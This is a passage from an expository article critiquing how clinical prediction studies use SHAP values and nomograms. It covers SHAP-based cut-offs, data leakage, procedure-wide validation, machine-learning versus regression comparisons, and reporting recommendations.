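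Chen et al. then used the value at which each predictor's SHAP values crossed zero as a cut-off between high and low risk. This value is where the predictor's contribution is average, rather than a medical threshold. In the invented model, risk rises steadily with age, yet the method would still give a cut-off at the mean age of 60, or at 65 in the clinic where that is the mean. Some of Chen et al.'s cut-offs are close to the median patient's values: 70 years for age (median 68), 100 for maximum heart rate (median 97) and 6 for a score of other illnesses (median 6).

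Cutting a continuous predictor in two also throws information away. Suppose the developer of the invented model replaced age with "under 60" and "60 or over". Everyone in a group would then get roughly the contribution of that group's average age, about 52 or 68. For two patients who both have diabetes and a pressure of 150, the predictions would be:

| Age | Risk with exact age | Risk with two age groups |
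|---|---|---|
| 59 | 36.4% | 27.3% |
| 61 | 39.2% | 49.5% |

A two-year difference in age now changes the risk by 22 percentage points instead of 3, while a 61-year-old and an 80-year-old get the same risk. If a predictor is normally distributed and has a straight-line effect, splitting it at the mean keeps only about 64% of the variation in its contribution.

Chen et al. built one nomogram with cut-offs and another with the original measurements. Their AUCs were nearly identical (0.837 and 0.838), but the nomogram with cut-offs had a better Brier score. Chen et al. also describe a patient whose temperature never rose above 32.6 °C on the first day and who died in intensive care. This patient's predicted risk of death was 94.6% with the cut-offs and 18.5% with the original measurements.

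The patient's death does not show that the 94.6% was correct, as they claim, since almost one in five patients with a true risk of 18.5% also die. A better argument is that the nomogram with original measurements assumes a straight line for temperature, so a very low temperature lowers the predicted risk. The other nomogram has two temperature cut-offs, 36.5 and 37.8 °C, and can treat both low and high temperatures as dangerous. A curve could do the same without making the risk jump at each cut-off. Chen et al. tried splines for temperature and found that the shape of the curve above 38 °C depended on the number of joined pieces in the spline. This is a reason to be unsure about the risk at high temperatures, and using cut-offs only hides that uncertainty.

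The test data were not independent either. Chen et al. tuned LightGBM to maximize AUC in the test patients, and used SHAP plots of the same patients to select predictors and cut-offs. Their "external" data came from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database from the same hospital, and they acknowledge that some patients are in both versions. It is therefore not surprising that most of the cut-offs were similar.

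Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning prognostication of gastroenteropancreatic neuroendocrine tumors*, studied far fewer patients, 337 at a Chinese hospital, with tumours of hormone-producing cells in the digestive system. The training set had 236 patients, of whom 41 died, and the test set had 101, of whom 17 died. Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest that chooses its splits more randomly, performed best of six survival models in the test set, with a C-index of 0.843.

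Fan and colleagues state that the test set took no part in choosing variables, which is true of the six models but not of the nomogram. They computed SHAP values for the test patients, selected the five leading predictors and then checked the nomogram's calibration in the same patients. A predictor that happened to be unusually informative in those 101 people was more likely to enter the nomogram and would also make its calibration look better.

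They may not have reported the nomogram's own calibration. The calibration slopes given for it at one, three and five years are 1.81, 1.67 and 1.89, which match those for Extra Trees after rounding. Another measure of calibration error also matches at all three time points. Two different models are unlikely to agree this closely, so the figures probably belong to Extra Trees.

Two of the five predictors, distant metastasis and cancer stage, overlap because stage IV means that the cancer has spread to distant organs. In the training set, 44 patients had distant metastases and 45 had stage IV disease. As with the two correlated blood tests earlier, one predictor's ruler could be long and the other's short, or even reversed, with little change in the predictions.

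### Validating the whole procedure

Testing only the final regression ignores the choices that led to it. If all 46 candidate predictors in the tumour study were useless and independent of one another, there would still be a 91% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. Someone who picked that predictor and tested it on the same patients would find that it appeared to predict the outcome. Choosing predictors by SHAP value and then testing them on the same patients carries the same risk.

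To measure the effect of these choices, researchers can repeat the whole procedure many times:

1. Set aside some patients and use the rest for training.
2. Tune and fit the machine-learning model on the training patients.
3. Compute SHAP values for the training patients, and choose predictors and cut-offs by a rule fixed in advance.
4. Fit the regression for the nomogram.
5. Test that regression on the patients set aside in step 1.

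The average result estimates how well a nomogram made this way predicts outcomes for new patients at the same hospital. The repetitions also show how stable the choices are. If the cut-off for age is 62 in one round and 74 in the next, there is little reason to trust the published cut-off.

Fan and colleagues did part of this. They drew 1,000 new samples from their training patients, and each of the five chosen predictors ranked among the top ten in at least 89% of them. This suggests that the predictors are not arbitrary, but reaching the top ten is easier than reaching the top five, and they ranked the predictors by a different measure of importance from the one they had used to select them. They also did not refit and test the nomogram for each sample.

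A test at another hospital is still necessary, because repeated sampling cannot show what happens when patients, measurements or treatments change. The test has to use the published nomogram with its coefficients unchanged. Fan and colleagues had data on 51,225 patients from SEER, a US cancer registry, but reported results only for the six original models, not for the nomogram. SEER also doesn't record one of the nomogram's five predictors, Ki-67, which measures how fast the tumour cells divide. Fan and colleagues filled it in from the tumour grade, so it added no information in the SEER data.

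Of the six studies, only those on leukaemia and on stroke prognosis report how the regression behind the nomogram performed at a hospital that had not supplied the training data. Arshi and colleagues found such external validation for only 17% of papers on clinical prediction models. None of the six studies includes an impact assessment, which would test whether using the model changes treatment or improves patients' outcomes.

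### When is a more complex model worth having?

A review by Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) compared machine learning with logistic regression in published clinical prediction studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the two methods had no average difference in AUC. Machine learning did better in the comparisons with a high risk of bias, which suggests that part of its apparent advantage came from how researchers had tested the models. Methods have improved since then, so these findings may not apply to current models.

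Three of the more recent studies allow a direct comparison of AUC or C-index in test patients:

| Study | Test patients | Regression | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 256 at the same hospital | 0.838 | 0.840 (neural network) |
| Guo and colleagues | 160 at a second hospital | 0.893 | 0.921 (support vector machine) |
| Fan and colleagues | 101 at the same hospital | 0.815 (lasso Cox) | 0.843 (Extra Trees) |
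| Fan and colleagues | 51,225 in the US registry | 0.675 (lasso Cox) | 0.740 (DeepSurv, a neural network) |

The machine-learning model scores higher in every comparison, but it was the best of several candidates, which tilts the comparison slightly in its favour. The first three differences are also small given the number of patients. In the 101 tumour patients, for instance, the confidence interval for the lasso (0.703 to 0.898) overlaps most of the interval for Extra Trees (0.762 to 0.914).

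The US registry is so large that chance cannot explain the difference. However, Fan and colleagues also fitted a Cox model to the registry, using the predictors of an earlier nomogram, and it reached 0.809. They attributed this to testing the model on its own training data, but overfitting should be negligible with 51,225 patients and a modest number of predictors. The model more likely did well because it learned from the population in which they tested it. Suitable data mattered more here than the choice of algorithm.

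The type of regression also affects how well machine learning compares. Fan and colleagues emphasise how much better machine learning did than an ordinary Cox model, which had a C-index of 0.621 in the test patients. That model had 46 predictors and was fitted to data with only 41 deaths, so it was bound to do badly. Cancer stage alone reached 0.772. A fair comparison would use a regression with the same predictors, curves where they are plausible, and a penalty that shrinks unreliable coefficients. In the heart transplant data described earlier, additive models with curves did as well as XGBoost.

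The performance of flexible models can also drop more on new patients. In the leukaemia study, the random forest detected 99% of severe pneumonia cases in the training data, which included the artificial patients, but only 58% in the held-out patients. For logistic regression, the figures were 87% and 65%.

Even a real improvement has to be large enough to change decisions. Li and colleagues point to the neural network's higher sensitivity, 0.739 compared with 0.674 for the regression. The network correctly flagged 34 of the 46 women with cancer or atypical hyperplasia, and the regression flagged 31. But the network also wrongly flagged 36 of the other 210 women, compared with 24 for the regression. Finding three more cases at the expense of twelve more false alarms is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the regression's threshold might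 have achieved much the same result.

A hospital could reasonably choose the complex model if it predicts better than a well-made regression in a large enough external sample, is well calibrated in that sample and leads to better decisions. Doctors should then see explanations of that model. If they use a nomogram of a simpler regression instead, their predictions will be only as accurate as that regression's.

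### What to report

The TRIPOD+AI guideline asks authors to describe the full model, for example with its formula or code, so that others can make predictions for new patients. It also asks them to report any method for dealing with a rare outcome and any recalibration afterwards. SHAP values and nomograms need some further details:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Which model each figure explains, and how well that model performed |
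| Equation | All coefficients, units and coding, with the intercept or baseline survival |
| Output scale | Log-odds, probability or another scale |
| Value function | Interventional, conditional or path-dependent |
| Reference population | Who the patients are, how many there are, and the base value |
| Software | Program, version, settings and any random seed |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the risk and the contributions, and sampling error if the program samples |
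| Causal claims | What the figures cannot show about treatment |

The equation's coefficients need enough decimal places. A blood pressure coefficient reported as 0.02 per mmHg could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, which is a range of 1.5 log-odds at a pressure of 150 mmHg. Leaving out the intercept is worse, because readers then can't calculate a risk from the equation. Li and colleagues list every coefficient but no intercept. Fan and colleagues provide the coefficients and the baseline survival function in their supplement.

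None of the six studies specifies the value function or the reference population in its description of SHAP. Guo et al. report using version 0.46.0 of the SHAP program, and Chen et al. report using version 0.41.0 and have published their code. A version number helps others repeat the analysis, but a doctor reading the chart still needs to know which reference population defines the "average patient".

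Researchers can easily report the uncertainty of SHAP values for a linear model. If the coefficient for diabetes in the invented model had a standard error of 0.15, the example patient's SHAP value of 0.72 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.96, treating the 20% prevalence as exact. The value for age is 0.60, so it might be unclear which of the two contributes more. Researchers can refit a complex model to resampled patients and show how much the SHAP values change.

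Causal claims need particular care. He and colleagues say that their SHAP analysis provides "mechanistic insights", and Guo and colleagues suggest that theirs can inform stroke prevention. Neither analysis was designed to estimate the effect of changing a predictor. Huang and colleagues state in their methods that SHAP values are not evidence of a biological mechanism, but their results describe how age and RDW-SD together "drive immune vulnerability", which is causal language.

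For the example patient, a complete description could be as short as this. The confidence interval assumes an invented standard error of 0.2 for the patient's log-odds:

> The nomogram and the SHAP values explain the same logistic regression: log-odds = −8 + 0.06 × age in years + 0.9 × diabetes (1 = yes, 0 = no) + 0.02 × systolic pressure in mmHg. For a 70-year-old with diabetes and a pressure of 150, the predicted risk is 52.5% (95% confidence interval 42.8% to 62.1%). The nomogram gives 75.0 points for age, 41.7 for pressure and 37.5 for diabetes, counted from a 40-year-old without diabetes whose pressure is 100. One point equals 0.024 log-odds. The interventional SHAP values, in log-odds, are 0.72 for diabetes, 0.60 for age and 0.30 for pressure. Their base value is −1.52, the average log-odds in a general population with a mean age of 60, a mean pressure of 135 and a diabetes prevalence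 of 20%. The SHAP values are calculated from the coefficients and these averages, so they have no error from sampling reference patients. The confidence interval covers uncertainty in the coefficients but not differences between hospitals. Neither the points nor the SHAP values show how much treatment would lower this patient's risk.

A real paper would add the outcome, the time span, the software, and the model's discrimination and calibration in an external group of patients. If it also included a SHAP plot of another model, the caption should give that model's prediction for the same patient. A reader who sees 52.5% under the nomogram and 61% under the SHAP plot will know that the SHAP bars do not explain the nomogram's 52.5%.
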